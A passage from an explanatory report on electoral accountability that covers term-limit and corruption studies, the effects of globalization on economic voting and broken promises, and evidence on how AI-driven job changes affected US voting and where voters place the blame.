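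cost of an effort of K ÷ θ ≤ S

where S, the stake, is how much better off the incumbent expects to be after winning the next election than after losing it. If circumstances are so bad that the effort would cost more than S, the incumbent does nothing and accepts defeat.

Suppose θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, each unit of effort lowers the incumbent's payoff by one unit, and the stake is 0.8. The table shows what voters get at different thresholds.

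| Threshold K | How often the incumbent makes the effort | Average result for voters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.5 percent of terms | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 50 percent of terms | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 percent of terms | 0.09 |
| 0.8 or more | Never | 0 |

The incumbent usually wins re-election with very little effort when the threshold is 0.1, and usually gives up when it is 0.7. Voters in this example do best by setting the threshold at half the stake.

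The threat also fails if meeting the threshold makes little difference to the incumbent's chances. Some governments lose whatever they do, and others win whatever they do. The stake that matters is then

effective stake = S × (chance of re-election after meeting the threshold − chance after missing it)

If a government is certain to lose whether it governs well or badly, governing well does not improve its chance of re-election, so it makes no effort. In the earlier example of a country exposed to the world economy, governing well raised the chance of re-election by only ten percentage points, which would cut a stake of 0.8 to 0.08. The best threshold would fall to 0.04 and the average result to 0.02, a tenth of what voters got before.

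Ferejohn also argued that voters can demand more of politicians when office is more valuable, but only up to a point, after which politicians keep the extra value for themselves. He argued that competition between only two parties weakens the threat of defeat, because a defeated party can expect to return to power soon. A two-party system may therefore make the punishment milder, even if it makes it easier to see whom to blame.

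Divisions among voters can remove the threat of defeat. If all voters care only about their own benefits, the incumbent needs to satisfy only the majority that demands the least. Voters who are left out lower their demands to be included, until nobody demands anything. Voters can avoid this by judging the government on results for the country as a whole. Encouragingly, Budi found that views of the national economy predict votes better than personal finances do.

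In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on Ferejohn's original article, Gieczewski and Li (2023) corrected his conclusion that voters should apply the same threshold in every term. Voters do better with a threshold that becomes more lenient over time. Politicians then put in more effort early on, probably because easier later terms make re-election more valuable.

### Officeholders who cannot run again

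Politicians who cannot run again face no threat of defeat, so if that threat matters, they should behave differently from those who can. Term limits let researchers test this because they force out popular and unpopular officeholders alike.

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, studied US governors from 1950 to 1986. Their method, which Lai (2025) sets out in *Lecture 12*, a set of university slides, uses an equation of this form:

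policy = state effect + year effect + γ × (1 if the governor cannot run again, otherwise 0) + controls

The state effect allows for lasting differences between states, such as a tradition of high taxes, and the year effect for changes that affect the whole country. γ is then the difference in policy when the governor cannot run again. Besley and Case found that taxes, spending and other policies responded to a binding term limit if the governor was a Democrat. Taxes and spending per person were higher under governors who could not run again.

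But when the same two economists added data up to the mid-1990s in a 2003 article, they found that the effect had gradually disappeared, and suspected that they had left something out. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, proposed that the missing factor was how many terms the limit allowed. In the 1950s most governors who could not run again were in their first term, because their states allowed only one. Many of these states later allowed two terms, so governors who could not run again had usually won re-election once. They had less reason to work hard, but they were probably more able than the average newcomer.

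Alt and colleagues separated the effect of the threat of defeat from the effect of competence, using data from 14 states that switched from a one-term to a two-term limit. To measure the effect of the threat, they compared first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who could not, since both groups had won the same number of elections. To measure the effect of competence, they compared second-term and first-term governors who could not run again, since only the second-term governors had already won re-election.

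| Outcome | Effect of being able to run again | Effect of having won re-election |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5 percent lower | About 4 percent lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4 percent lower | About 3 percent lower |
| Interest rate on state debt | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
| Annual economic growth | 0.7 points higher | 0.5 points higher (not statistically significant) |

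These estimates explain why the earlier effect vanished. Governors limited to one term spent about 5 percent more than first-term governors who could run again. Governors in their second and final term spent only about 1 percent more than the same group, because their greater competence almost made up for their weaker incentive. An equation that treats all term-limited governors alike will show a shrinking effect as those limited to one term are replaced by those in a second and final term.

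A state might abolish its one-term limit to keep an unusually good governor, so Alt and colleagues repeated the analysis without the governors who were in office when the rules changed. The effects stayed about the same or grew. They could not tell how much of the competence effect came from voters removing weak governors and how much from experience in the job.

The growth estimate of 0.7 points is the most striking, at about a quarter of these states' average growth rate, but it is also the least certain. When Alt and colleagues compared states with two-term limits to states without term limits, being able to run again still appeared to lower taxes and borrowing costs, but the effect on growth was smaller and not statistically significant.

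Lower taxes and spending are also a debatable measure of good government. Alt and colleagues chose them partly because earlier research found that voters punish governors who let them rise quickly, but a parent who wants smaller classes might prefer a governor who spends more. The same difficulty arises with American judges. In a study that Alt and colleagues summarize, Sanford Gordon and Gregory Huber found that judges who faced competitive partisan elections gave harsher sentences than judges who faced only a yes-or-no vote on keeping them, and that the difference came mainly from their incentives. The threat of defeat changed how the judges sentenced, but harsher sentences aren't necessarily better.

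### Corruption in Brazilian towns

Corruption is a less ambiguous outcome, because few voters want their mayor to steal. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. In the town of Itapetinga, the auditors found that 12 of 16 school lunch contracts had attracted only one bid, from a firm owned by the mayor's brother. The town had announced each contract only an hour before the bidding deadline.

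*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan 2011) uses these reports to measure corruption in 476 municipalities. Brazilian mayors can serve at most two terms in a row, so only first-term mayors can run for re-election. Corruption affected 5.5 percent of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4 percent under second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan estimate that corruption was 27 percent lower under first-term mayors, a difference of about $55,000 for an average municipality.

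Second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways, and Ferraz and Finan checked several of them:

- Towns that re-elect their mayor may be more tolerant of corruption. Among towns where the previous mayor had only just won or lost re-election, the estimated gap was at least as large, at 3 to 5 percentage points, though less precise.
- Re-elected mayors may be more skillful politicians, including at stealing. The gap remained when the comparison included only those first-term mayors who went on to win re-election.
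- Mayors may learn to steal over time. But first-term mayors who had held local office before were also less corrupt than second-term mayors.

The gap was 9 percentage points in towns without local media, though the sample included only about 80 such towns. There was little gap in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, perhaps because the risk of exposure or prosecution restrained mayors who no longer had to worry about voters.

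Later evidence is weaker. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used GPT-4 to classify 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015, about 185,000 pages. Auditors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to find any corruption under first-term mayors, but the number of cases and the share of money involved did not differ significantly. When the comparison covered only close elections, none of the three measures differed significantly.

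The results depended on the period. First-term mayors were less corrupt in the audits of 2003 and 2004, no less corrupt from 2005 to 2012, and less corrupt again from 2013 to 2015. Dahis and colleagues think the courts partly explain this. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution within five years than those elected in 2000, and the risk fell again for those elected in 2012. If all mayors fear prison, the added fear of losing an election may change their behavior little. This explanation fits the small gap in towns with a prosecutor and suggests that the threat of electoral defeat matters most where no other authority is likely to punish misconduct.

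### What improves after a turnover

Evidence about national governments is harder to get, because few countries change their term limits and each has only one government at a time. A country that votes out its government may already have been in trouble, so Marx and colleagues again compared elections that the challenger barely won with those the challenger barely lost.

For each election, they subtracted the country's performance in the year before from its average performance over the following four years. They then fitted one line to these changes for elections the incumbent won and another for elections the incumbent lost, and measured the gap between the lines at a margin of zero. Their main estimate uses about 860 elections with margins of up to 14 points.

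Turnover raised a general index of performance, which combines the economy, human development and the quality of democracy, by 0.28 standard deviations. If countries' results follow a bell curve, this would move a country from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The economic part of the index rose by 0.27 standard deviations. Inflation improved most (0.43), followed by trade as a share of GDP (0.25). The quality of democracy also improved (0.19). The estimates for unemployment and human development were positive but not statistically significant. The estimate for growth in GDP per person was 0.04, with a margin of error too wide to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

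The effects tended to be larger after presidential elections, in less democratic countries and where leaders faced weaker checks, but most of these differences were not statistically significant. The main results largely held for elections that took place when world oil prices were unfavorable and even a decent government might have lost. Incumbents who lose close elections are therefore probably not just the worst ones.

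These are effects of replacing a government, which could be quite different from the effect of the threat of defeat. If fear of the voters made every government in a country do the best job possible, a new government could do no better than the old one, and the measured effect of turnover would be zero. If governments instead ignored the threat and grew lazier every year, turnover would have a large measured effect because it would bring in fresher people. Governments that narrowly won and those that narrowly lost also faced the same threat during the previous term, so comparing what happened after the election cannot show what the threat achieved before it.

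Some of the turnover effect may still come from incentives. Marx and colleagues found that perceived corruption fell after a turnover, and that the gap between new leaders and re-elected ones widened during the term. New leaders need to build a reputation before the next election. A leader who has barely survived may expect to lose next time, which would weaken the incentive to govern well, just as a term limit does. If so, part of the measured benefit of turnover comes from discouraged incumbents governing badly when they stay.

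### Leaders' survival and economic performance

If voters punish poor economic results, leaders who preside over them should lose office sooner. In *Democracy, Elections, and Accountability for Economic Outcomes*, Cheibub and Przeworski (1999) looked for this pattern in 135 countries, mostly between 1950 and 1990. They estimated how a head of government's chance of staying in office each year depended on the economy and on time already served. They concluded that elections do not enforce economic accountability in democracies. The result is more surprising because they counted a country as a democracy only if its governing parties had lost an election and given up power at some time, so defeat was a real possibility.

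The economy could easily move votes and still have too small an effect on leaders' survival to detect in the data. *Elections and accountability for the economy* points out that scholars disagree about what accountability requires. Some insist that voters remove governments that perform badly, while most require only that such governments lose votes. The difference is large in practice. Suppose that a recession lowers the incumbent's share of the vote by two percentage points in a two-party contest, and that this share would otherwise have been equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60 percent. The recession changes the winner only if the incumbent would have received between 50 and 52 percent, which happens one time in ten. If elections take place every four years, a recession in a randomly chosen year therefore raises the chance of defeat in that year by only 2.5 percentage points.

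Many leaders also lose office without losing an election. Cheibub and Przeworski counted 310 peaceful changes of prime minister in the period they studied, and other politicians rather than voters brought about 148 of them (48 percent). Fear of the next election explains some of these changes, but others result from scandals, rivalries and policy disputes, which don't necessarily depend on economic growth.

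The threat of defeat can be strong even when the link between performance and survival is weak. If a school expels anyone caught cheating, and fear of expulsion stops all cheating, its records will show no connection between the two. Governments that fear voters may likewise avoid the worst mistakes. The remaining differences in growth would then come mostly from luck, and sensible voters would discount them. The survival data would look the same if voters never punished any government.

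The studies are easiest to reconcile by separating outcomes that officials control, such as the budget a governor proposes or whether a mayor steals, from those they only partly control. The evidence that the threat of defeat changes conduct is fairly good for the first kind, though it comes from state and local governments and, in Brazil, varies with the strength of the courts. The evidence is thin for national growth, which depends on much besides the government. Growth did not clearly improve after a turnover or clearly affect how long leaders stayed in office. The main exception is the 0.7-point gain under American governors, which comes from 14 mostly southern states.

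## What open markets did to electoral accountability

Between 1970 and the mid-2000s, rich democracies opened steadily to foreign goods, investors and firms. Their governments lost some control over their economies, but citizens kept voting. Globalization is therefore the closest precedent for a shift of control from governments to AI systems and the firms that run them. Researchers have had decades to study whether voters lost leverage and whether any loss showed up in the usual measures of accountability.

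### Room to maneuver

François Mitterrand won the French presidency in 1981 with a program of 110 proposals, including higher welfare payments, job creation and the nationalization of banks and major industries. The new government carried out many of them and soon faced higher inflation and a strained budget. France belonged to the European Monetary System, whose members had to keep their currencies within a narrow range of one another. Some of Mitterrand's advisers wanted to leave the system and devalue the franc further. Others pointed out that a weaker franc would raise the price of oil, which France imported. In March 1983 the government decided to stay in the system, and it raised taxes and cut spending.

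Mitterrand was legally free to leave, but leaving would have had serious consequences. A government's room to maneuver is the range of policies it can adopt without unacceptable consequences, given markets, treaties and mobile firms. *Promises made, promises kept?* (Schneider and Thomson 2026) describes several ways open markets narrow it. Treaties forbid some policies. Trade-dependent firms lobby against others, and may threaten to move abroad. Governments also plan their spending without knowing whether a foreign recession will reduce their tax revenue. Large countries are constrained too. In April 2025 President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs, then partly suspended them within weeks amid turmoil in financial markets.

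Scholars disagree about how much freedom to act governments have lost. Park (2023), in *How does economic openness affect the relative economic voting?*, cites Duane Swank's finding that some states had lost control over exchange rates and monetary policy but could still do a good deal to promote employment. Other economists and political scientists found that the countries most dependent on trade had the biggest governments and most generous social programs. But Kosmidis acknowledges in *International Constraints and Electoral Decisions* that high spending is imperfect evidence of freedom to act. A government may spend heavily on unemployment benefits because it cannot prevent layoffs.

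### Two predictions about open economies

In *Voting in open economies* (2007), Hellwig and Samuels used elections in 75 countries over 27 years to test two competing predictions. Their government constraint hypothesis is that exposure to the world economy weakens the connection between economic performance and support for the incumbent. The other prediction is that exposure strengthens the connection, because people whose jobs depend on foreign markets may watch the economy more closely and may expect more protection from their government.

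A simple way to compare the predictions is to let the economic-vote coefficient depend on openness:

effect of one more point of growth on the incumbent's vote = b₀ + b₁ × openness

If the constraint hypothesis is right, b₁ is negative. Suppose b₀ is 0.8, b₁ is −0.004, and openness is a country's exports plus imports as a percentage of GDP. One more percentage point of growth then raises the incumbent's vote share by 0.6 percentage points in a country where trade equals 50 percent of GDP, but by only 0.2 points where it equals 150 percent.

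Hellwig and Samuels found support for the constraint hypothesis. Their sample was large for this field, but countries that trade a lot differ from other countries in many ways. They tend to be small, for example, because a small country cannot make everything it needs. Researchers who compare countries can mistake the effects of such differences for the effect of openness.

Following the same countries over time avoids part of this problem. Park reports that a 2019 study by Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck did this for seven European countries since 1950 and found that the effect of growth on the vote was stable whatever the level of trade. This is evidence against the constraint hypothesis in Western Europe, where economies opened a great deal in that period, though the hypothesis may still hold in poorer or newer democracies.

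### Excuses and unreadable signals

Suppose a courier keeps arriving late. One customer doesn't complain because she knows that a bridge is closed, and she may forgive every delay. Another doesn't complain because he can't tell whether the cause is traffic or laziness, so he stops judging the courier by the arrival time.

Voters in an open economy may similarly excuse a government they believe is powerless, or they may find economic results too hard to interpret. In a 2006 article, Fernández-Albertos argued that the economic vote is weaker because voters place less value on information about the economy when it is highly vulnerable to conditions abroad, much as the selection account predicts.

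Voters lose leverage over a government they always excuse for poor economic results, because it can then neglect the policies it still controls. If voters only find the results hard to interpret, better comparisons with other countries could help them judge the government.

There is little evidence that voters widely excuse their governments. If they did, people in open economies should see those in power as less able to make a difference. Jack Vowles compared surveys from about 40 countries and found no such pattern. Kosmidis describes an American experiment in which only a few educated partisans blamed international actors. In Spain, partisans differed in how much they blamed actors outside the government, but these differences appeared to cancel out across the whole sample.

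Kayser and Peress proposed another explanation in 2016. If trade synchronizes countries' booms and slumps, each country's growth will differ less from its neighbors', so voters who benchmark will have less to reward or punish. Park looked for this convergence in 30 countries since the 1980s, comparing each country's growth with that of the foreign economy its news media covered most. The gaps were about as large in open economies as in closed ones.

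### Comparing governments in an open economy

Park argues that openness can make voters better judges of their governments, partly because trade brings news about trading partners. In a 38-country study he cites, trade was the strongest predictor of how much the media covered a foreign country. Similar trading economies also tend to suffer the same outside shocks, so any remaining gap between them is better evidence of how well their governments performed.

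To test this, Park studied 156 elections in 29 countries, most of them rich democracies. He estimated how growth at home and growth in the benchmark country affected the vote for the chief executive's party, and whether trade changed either effect. If growth at home rises by three percentage points while growth in the benchmark country stays the same, he estimates that the party gains about 3.7 percentage points of the vote when trade equals 150 percent of GDP, but only about 0.7 points when it equals 50 percent. If growth rises by three points in both countries, he estimates that the party in the more open economy gains almost nothing.

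These results and those of Hellwig and Samuels could both be right. Suppose voters ignore growth that their country shares with its neighbors, and vote only on the difference. In a fairly closed economy, the difference has a variance of 3 and shared growth a variance of 1. If each point of difference is worth 0.6 points of the vote, a researcher who measures only domestic growth will find a coefficient of

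0.6 × 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.45

The country then opens its markets. The variance of shared growth rises to 6, and voters, who now see more foreign news, give each point of difference a weight of 0.8. The researcher now finds

0.8 × 3 ÷ (3 + 6) = 0.27

Measured economic voting has fallen by about 40 percent, even though voters now pay more attention to the part of economic growth from which they can learn the most about the government.

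Park's evidence is too fragile to settle the matter, however. The effect of openness disappeared when he compared each country with several others instead of one, and he found no effect for unemployment. His estimates also imply that a government gains no electoral benefit from outperforming the benchmark when trade is about 27 percent of GDP, which is close to the American level. That is hard to reconcile with the strong economic voting that other researchers find in US presidential elections.

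Marco Giuliani's 2019 study, which Park summarizes, compared elections before and after the Great Recession, the world slump that began in 2008. Giuliani did find that unemployment hurt governments more in more integrated countries. Both researchers therefore reject the idea that economic voting has generally weakened, but they disagree about which economic results voters in open economies care about.

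### Euro-area governments under outside constraint

Governments that use the euro cannot set their own interest rates or devalue their currency, and European Union rules limit their deficits. Greece, Ireland and Portugal lost still more control over economic policy after the financial crisis, when they could no longer borrow at affordable rates. European partners and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lent them money in installments, on condition that they adopted agreed policies.

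Lobo and Pannico (2020) point out in *Increased economic salience or blurring of responsibility?* that the crisis could have affected economic voting in opposite ways. The economy became more important to voters, which should have strengthened economic voting. But more economic policy was also being made at the European level, which could have made it harder to hold national governments responsible.

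Voters punished governments by removing the main governing party in Ireland, Portugal and Spain in 2011, and in Greece in 2012. The defeat rate in these four countries was 100 percent at a time when their governments had unusually little control. In Ireland and Portugal, the new governments largely continued the loan programs their predecessors had agreed to.

Kosmidis cites studies that found strong economic voting in all four countries, and his own analysis suggests that it grew in Greece during the IMF program. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters punish constrained governments less. But the slump was exceptionally deep, and it might have produced even more economic voting if governments had been free to act. As Kosmidis notes, a proper test would require a comparison with countries in similar economic trouble whose governments were less constrained.

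Kosmidis therefore ran an experiment in June 2014, in which interviewers telephoned about 1,100 people in Greece. The loan program was due to end within months, so it was plausible either that Greek governments would soon decide economic policy or that outside institutions would keep control. He randomly assigned respondents to hear different accounts of who would be responsible for policy. The interviewers then asked respondents how they expected the economy to do and how they would vote.

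If voters excuse constrained governments, economic expectations should have affected votes less among people who heard that the government would have little room to act. The effect was strong and about the same size in every group. The experiment could easily have missed a modest difference, since each group contained only a fraction of the sample. A short description may also have done little to change the minds of Greeks who had been arguing about the lenders for four years. But a large difference would probably have shown up.

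In January 2015 the left-wing party Syriza won the Greek election after campaigning against austerity. It signed a third loan agreement that summer, and in September it won again.

### Keeping promises in an open economy

Campaign promises give voters something more specific to judge than growth. A government may be unable to bring unemployment down to 4 percent, but it can usually pass the jobs bill it promised. Schneider and Thomson argue that voters in open economies care more about promises because growth there is a weaker sign of a government's competence.

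The first question was whether open economies make promises harder to keep. The data cover 7,770 promises by parties that went on to serve in 57 governments, taken from 81 election programs in 12 countries between the 1970s and the 2010s. To count, a promise had to commit the party to a specific action or outcome that researchers could later check. Country specialists judged whether the government had kept it fully, partly or not at all. For example, a government that promised to cut a tax from 25 to 20 percent, but cut it only to 23, had partly kept its promise.

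Governing parties at least partly kept 61 percent of their promises, more than their reputation suggests. The figure was 86 percent for single-party governments in Britain and 57 percent for parties in Dutch coalitions, where they have to compromise with their partners.

Schneider and Thomson measured openness with an index that combines trade and investment flows with the rules that govern them. The index averages 74 in their sample, and most countries fall within 12 points of that. They estimate that a promise has an 81 percent chance of being at least partly kept in a country that scores about 50, and a 50 percent chance in one that scores about 85. Each 12-point rise in the index reduces the odds by 38 percent.

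The size of this effect is uncertain. Promise-keeping shows no clear trend over time, even though openness rose for most of the period. Schneider and Thomson reply that many other things affect whether governments keep their promises. They control for more than a dozen of these, as well as for lasting differences between countries, but 81 election programs is a small sample for an analysis with so many controls. An earlier analysis of individual promises gave similar results, which makes the direction of the effect more credible than its exact size.

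Two further results suggest that firms and investors are an important part of the explanation. Actual flows of goods and money had a clearer effect than treaties and other rules. Openness also mattered more for left-wing parties, whose plans for regulation and spending more often conflict with what investors want. The effect was not statistically significant for the more right-wing parties, whose programs made up just over half the sample.

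Right-wing parties can still face the same difficulty. From 2010 Britain's Conservatives promised to reduce net migration to "the tens of thousands" a year. But EU citizens had a legal right to work in Britain, many employers wanted to hire them, and by 2015 net migration had passed 330,000. The Conservatives won a majority that year anyway. The broken promise became damaging later, when campaigners for leaving the EU urged voters to "take back control."

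### Stronger punishment with weaker control

Schneider and Thomson studied how breaking promises affected governing parties' vote share in 69 elections in 14 countries between 1977 and 2015. Governing parties lost 4.6 percentage points on average. The study's model predicts almost no loss for a party that kept all its promises, a loss of about 5 points for one that broke 40 percent of them, and a loss of 15 points for one that broke them all. High unemployment and inflation also reduced governing parties' vote share, so voters still judged governments on the economy.

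Governments lost more votes for breaking promises in more open economies, where they also found promises harder to keep. The loss was statistically significant only in countries with at least average openness.

A heavier punishment does not necessarily give a government more reason to try, even if it looks like strong accountability. In the hypothetical example below, a government has made 100 promises.

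| | Closed economy | Open economy |
|---|---|---|
| Promises broken if the government tries hard | 20 | 50 |
| Promises broken if it makes little effort | 50 | 55 |
| Vote lost for each broken promise (percentage points) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total loss if it tries hard (points) | 2 | 10 |
| Vote saved by trying hard (points) | 3 | 1 |

Voters in the open economy punish each broken promise twice as heavily as voters in the closed economy, and a hardworking government loses five times as much of the vote. But trying hard saves the government one point of the vote in the open economy, compared with three in the closed one. A researcher who looked only at how severely voters punish governments would conclude that accountability was stronger in the open economy, even though the incentive to govern well was weaker there.

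Whether real open economies resemble this one depends on how much effort still matters there, which Schneider and Thomson did not measure. Some governments may break promises because they cannot keep them, while others may never have wanted to keep them and use world markets as an excuse.

Such excuses seem to help only a little. In 2024 Schneider and Thomson ran a survey experiment in the United States in which 1,407 of the participants read about a fictional state politician who belonged to their own party and shared their view of tax breaks for large companies. He clearly promised to vote in line with that view, then either kept or broke his promise. Half of these participants also read that conditions abroad had changed after the election. Those who opposed tax breaks read that companies were moving to countries with lower taxes, and those who favored them read that a world slump was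 reducing the state's revenue.

| Average rating of the politician (0 to 10) | Kept the promise | Broke the promise | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news from abroad | 6.75 | 4.37 | 2.38 |
| News that made the promise harder to keep | 6.65 | 4.81 | 1.84 |

News of outside events reduced the blame for a broken promise by 0.44 points, but the credit for a kept one by only 0.10. Schneider and Thomson call the reduction in blame very small, though it made the penalty 23 percent smaller. They had not planned this comparison in advance, and the result only just reached statistical significance. Participants rated how much they liked a politician, which is not the same as voting.

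The experiment shows that people dislike broken promises even when they know about an outside cause. Only the 69 elections support the claim that people dislike them more in open economies, because the experiment's participants all lived in the same country.

Voters do not punish every broken promise. Before Australia's 2022 election, Labor promised to keep a planned tax cut that mainly benefited high earners. In January 2024, after a sharp rise in living costs, it halved the cut for them and gave the money to people on lower and middle incomes. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed the lasting effects of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Labor increased its majority in 2025, perhaps because many more voters gained from the broken promise than lost.

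Mitterrand's Socialists received almost 5 million fewer votes in the 1984 European Parliament election than in the 1981 presidential election, although European elections always attract fewer voters. They also did badly in the 1986 parliamentary election. In 2025 a researcher working with Schneider and Thomson interviewed 18 people, now aged between 70 and 88, who had voted for Mitterrand in 1981. Fourteen of them talked realistically about the economic limits the government had faced, and 17 still felt attached to the Socialists. But 12 had lost trust in political parties generally, including at least eight of the 14 who talked realistically about the limits. The researcher found the interviewees through personal contacts, so they were not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that voters can understand the limits on a government and still not forgive it.

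### Parties that listen to markets

Politicians who have to satisfy investors as well as voters may pay less attention to voters long before an election. *Responding to Voters or Responding to Markets*, by Ezrow and Hellwig, looks for this effect in elections in 20 rich democracies from the 1970s to 2010. Parties have an electoral reason to follow the average voter left or right, but they followed less closely as their countries became more dependent on the world economy. Ezrow and Hellwig argue that politicians had turned some of their attention from voters to markets.

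This finding bears directly on anticipation, although voters may still judge a party on its results even if it ignores a shift in opinion. The finding is also disputed, and *Do perceived economic constraints affect performance voting* cites a 2021 study by Devine and Ibenskas as a dissenting view.

Schneider and Thomson found that parties did respond to some voter pressure. Center-right parties in 31 countries moved toward the center on economic issues between 1970 and 2020. Schneider and Thomson attribute this shift partly to voters' demands for protection from the risks of open markets. These parties also used more populist rhetoric, perhaps to win votes without promising expensive policies.

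Politicians who expect punishment can also protect themselves by making promises that nobody can check. Schneider and Thomson studied 293 English-language election programs from six countries and found that parties used vaguer language when their countries were more exposed to the world economy, though they did not make fewer promises. In their experiment, participants punished a politician less for acting against their wishes if his promise had been vague. Politicians therefore still responded to the threat of defeat, but partly by avoiding clear commitments.

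### What the measures registered

The defeat rate rose worldwide as markets were opening, but nobody could infer from the rise that governments were losing control over the economy. Powell and Whitten's clarity index could not measure this loss of control either, because it leaves out constraints from abroad.

Economic voting is the standard measure that should have fallen as markets opened, but researchers disagree about whether it did. Hellwig and Samuels found that openness weakened it across 75 countries, but long-run data from Western Europe show no trend, and economic voting was strong in the euro-area countries whose governments had the least freedom. The clearest signs of constraint appeared in things few researchers measure, such as how many promises governments keep and how closely parties follow public opinion. Schneider and Thomson could link openness to broken promises only because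 country specialists had checked thousands of promises against what governments had done.

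## Whom voters hold responsible for AI's effects on jobs

When an insurance company starts using AI to process claims and stops hiring clerks, an applicant who can't find work could blame the company, the developer of the AI system, foreign competition or the government. Voters can remove only the government, and they can hold it accountable for AI's effects on jobs only if they connect those effects with what the government does.

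Voters can reward or punish a government for AI's effects on jobs without thinking about AI. If AI creates jobs, people may notice only that work is easy to find, and reward the incumbent as they would in any other boom. A government facing such voters has a reason to create jobs, but no special reason to handle AI well.

### AI jobs and the 2024 presidential vote

The main evidence from real elections concerns jobs that AI created. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, studied how US counties' votes changed between the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. They used job advertisements from Lightcast, a data company that collects them from more than 40,000 job boards, newspapers and employers' websites. For each occupation in each county, they calculated how much the share of vacancies asking for AI skills had changed. They then added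 up these changes, giving more weight to occupations that employed more people locally:

growth in AI demand = sum over occupations of (change in AI share of vacancies × occupation's share of local jobs in 2009)

If accountants hold 10 percent of a county's jobs, and the share of accounting vacancies that mention AI skills rises by one percentage point, accounting adds 0.1 points to the county's total. Economists call this a shift-share design. The job shares used as weights come from 2009, so people who moved to the county during the AI boom cannot affect them. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 also helps the design, because few employers can have planned for it.

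Antoniades and colleagues compared 2,715 counties, controlling for differences between congressional districts and for population, education, industry, union strength, Chinese imports, industrial robots and Covid-19. Where AI demand grew by one standard deviation more, the Democratic share of the vote was 3.4 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval about 2.2 to 4.6). The Democrats' national vote share fell between the two elections, so in many of these counties their share probably fell by less than it otherwise would have.

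The same analysis found no comparable effect between 2016 and 2020, before most firms had adopted AI. This is evidence against the idea that these counties had been drifting toward the Democrats for years.

The effect is surprisingly large. One standard deviation is only about one extra AI vacancy per thousand, so the people who filled these jobs could not have moved the vote by 3.4 points on their own. Antoniades and colleagues argue that firms that adopt AI also expand and create other jobs. But firms may also have advertised for AI skills in places that were already growing for reasons the controls missed. The estimates are also hard to reconcile. In a two-party contest, gaining 3.4 points of the vote improves a party's margin by almost 7 points, but the estimated rise in the Democrats' margin of victory was only about half a point, though the paper may define that margin more narrowly.

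### Rewarding the incumbent or moving left

The Democrats held the presidency in 2024, so voters may have rewarded them for a strong local job market. But the Democrats were also the party of the left, and AI jobs attract educated workers to a county, where they tend to vote for the left. Antoniades and colleagues call this change in who lives in a county a composition effect.

Researchers found signs of both economic voting and a composition effect. The Democrats gained about 5 points in counties where Republicans had previously won more than 70 percent of the vote, but only about 2 points in Democratic strongholds. The share of residents with a university education rose in Democratic areas but not in Republican strongholds, so newcomers can't easily explain the larger gain there. In surveys, approval of President Joe Biden rose mainly among moderates and independents, who also reported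 less unemployment and a better economy.

Arithmetic also suggests that newcomers cannot explain the whole effect. Suppose 60 percent of newcomers vote Democratic, compared with 40 percent of the people they replace. Replacing 1 percent of the electorate would then add 0.2 points to the Democratic vote share, so a gain of 3.4 points would require replacing 17 percent in four years.

Even so, longtime residents may have moved left for reasons other than economic voting. Antoniades and colleagues acknowledge that the incumbent in their study was "coincidentally left-wing". A similar AI boom under a Republican president would allow a better test. Let e be the part of the effect that rewards the incumbent, and c the part that helps the left whoever is in office:

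Democratic gain under a Democratic president = c + e = 3.4

Democratic gain under a Republican president = c − e

Where AI demand grew under a Republican president, the Democrats would lose 1.4 points if e is 2.4 and c is 1, but gain 2.6 points if e is 0.4 and c is 3. The 2028 presidential election will be the first chance to see whether they lose or gain, provided AI is still creating jobs in the places that adopt it.

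*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll of British workers between 1997 and 2017, which found that automation increased support for the incumbent party among workers who benefited from it. Labour governed until 2010 and the Conservatives led the government after that, so a general move to the left is unlikely to explain the result. The paper also cites German research that supports the composition effect. Regions that adopted more robots or information technology gained service jobs, and people in those jobs tended to hold progressive views.

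Neither the American nor the British result requires voters to know that AI or automation had helped them. Antoniades and colleagues used Google searches to test whether awareness of AI explained their results, and concluded that the job market was the more likely cause. If they are right, many voters gave Biden's party credit for a technology that a private company had released, much as Latin American voters gave presidents credit for commodity prices.

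### Blaming trade and immigration

If AI begins to destroy more jobs than it creates, voters may blame something other than AI. Earlier research that Antoniades and colleagues cite found that American workers under threat from automation tended to turn against trade and immigration. That research used a 2016 national survey in which about 2,650 people described their jobs in enough detail for researchers to estimate how easily computers could do them.

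People in more automatable jobs were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after controls for education, income, party and attitudes toward other ethnic groups. The pattern also held in occupations that imports barely threaten, such as teaching and waiting tables. Only three of 3,650 survey answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

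This evidence is indirect, because people in automatable jobs may dislike trade and immigration for other reasons. But they could plausibly be blaming imports and migrants for the effects of automation, because politicians can promise to stop both with tariffs and walls, while few voters would give up their computers to save someone's job.

A government can lose office because voters blame the wrong cause. Suppose a payroll clerk loses a job to software, blames imports, and helps to replace the president with a challenger who promises tariffs. The election counts as turnover, and the clerk's vote adds to measured economic voting. But the new president has learned that tariffs win votes, and has no more reason than the old one to help people who lose their jobs to software.

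### What laid-off workers blame

Few Americans who have lost a job blame AI for it. In Verasight's summer 2025 survey, *Few people pin job losses directly on AI*, 73 percent of people who had lost a job in the past year said AI had nothing to do with it, and 13 percent said AI had replaced them or reduced the need for their role. These figures come from only 139 people, so the margin of error is about 10 points.

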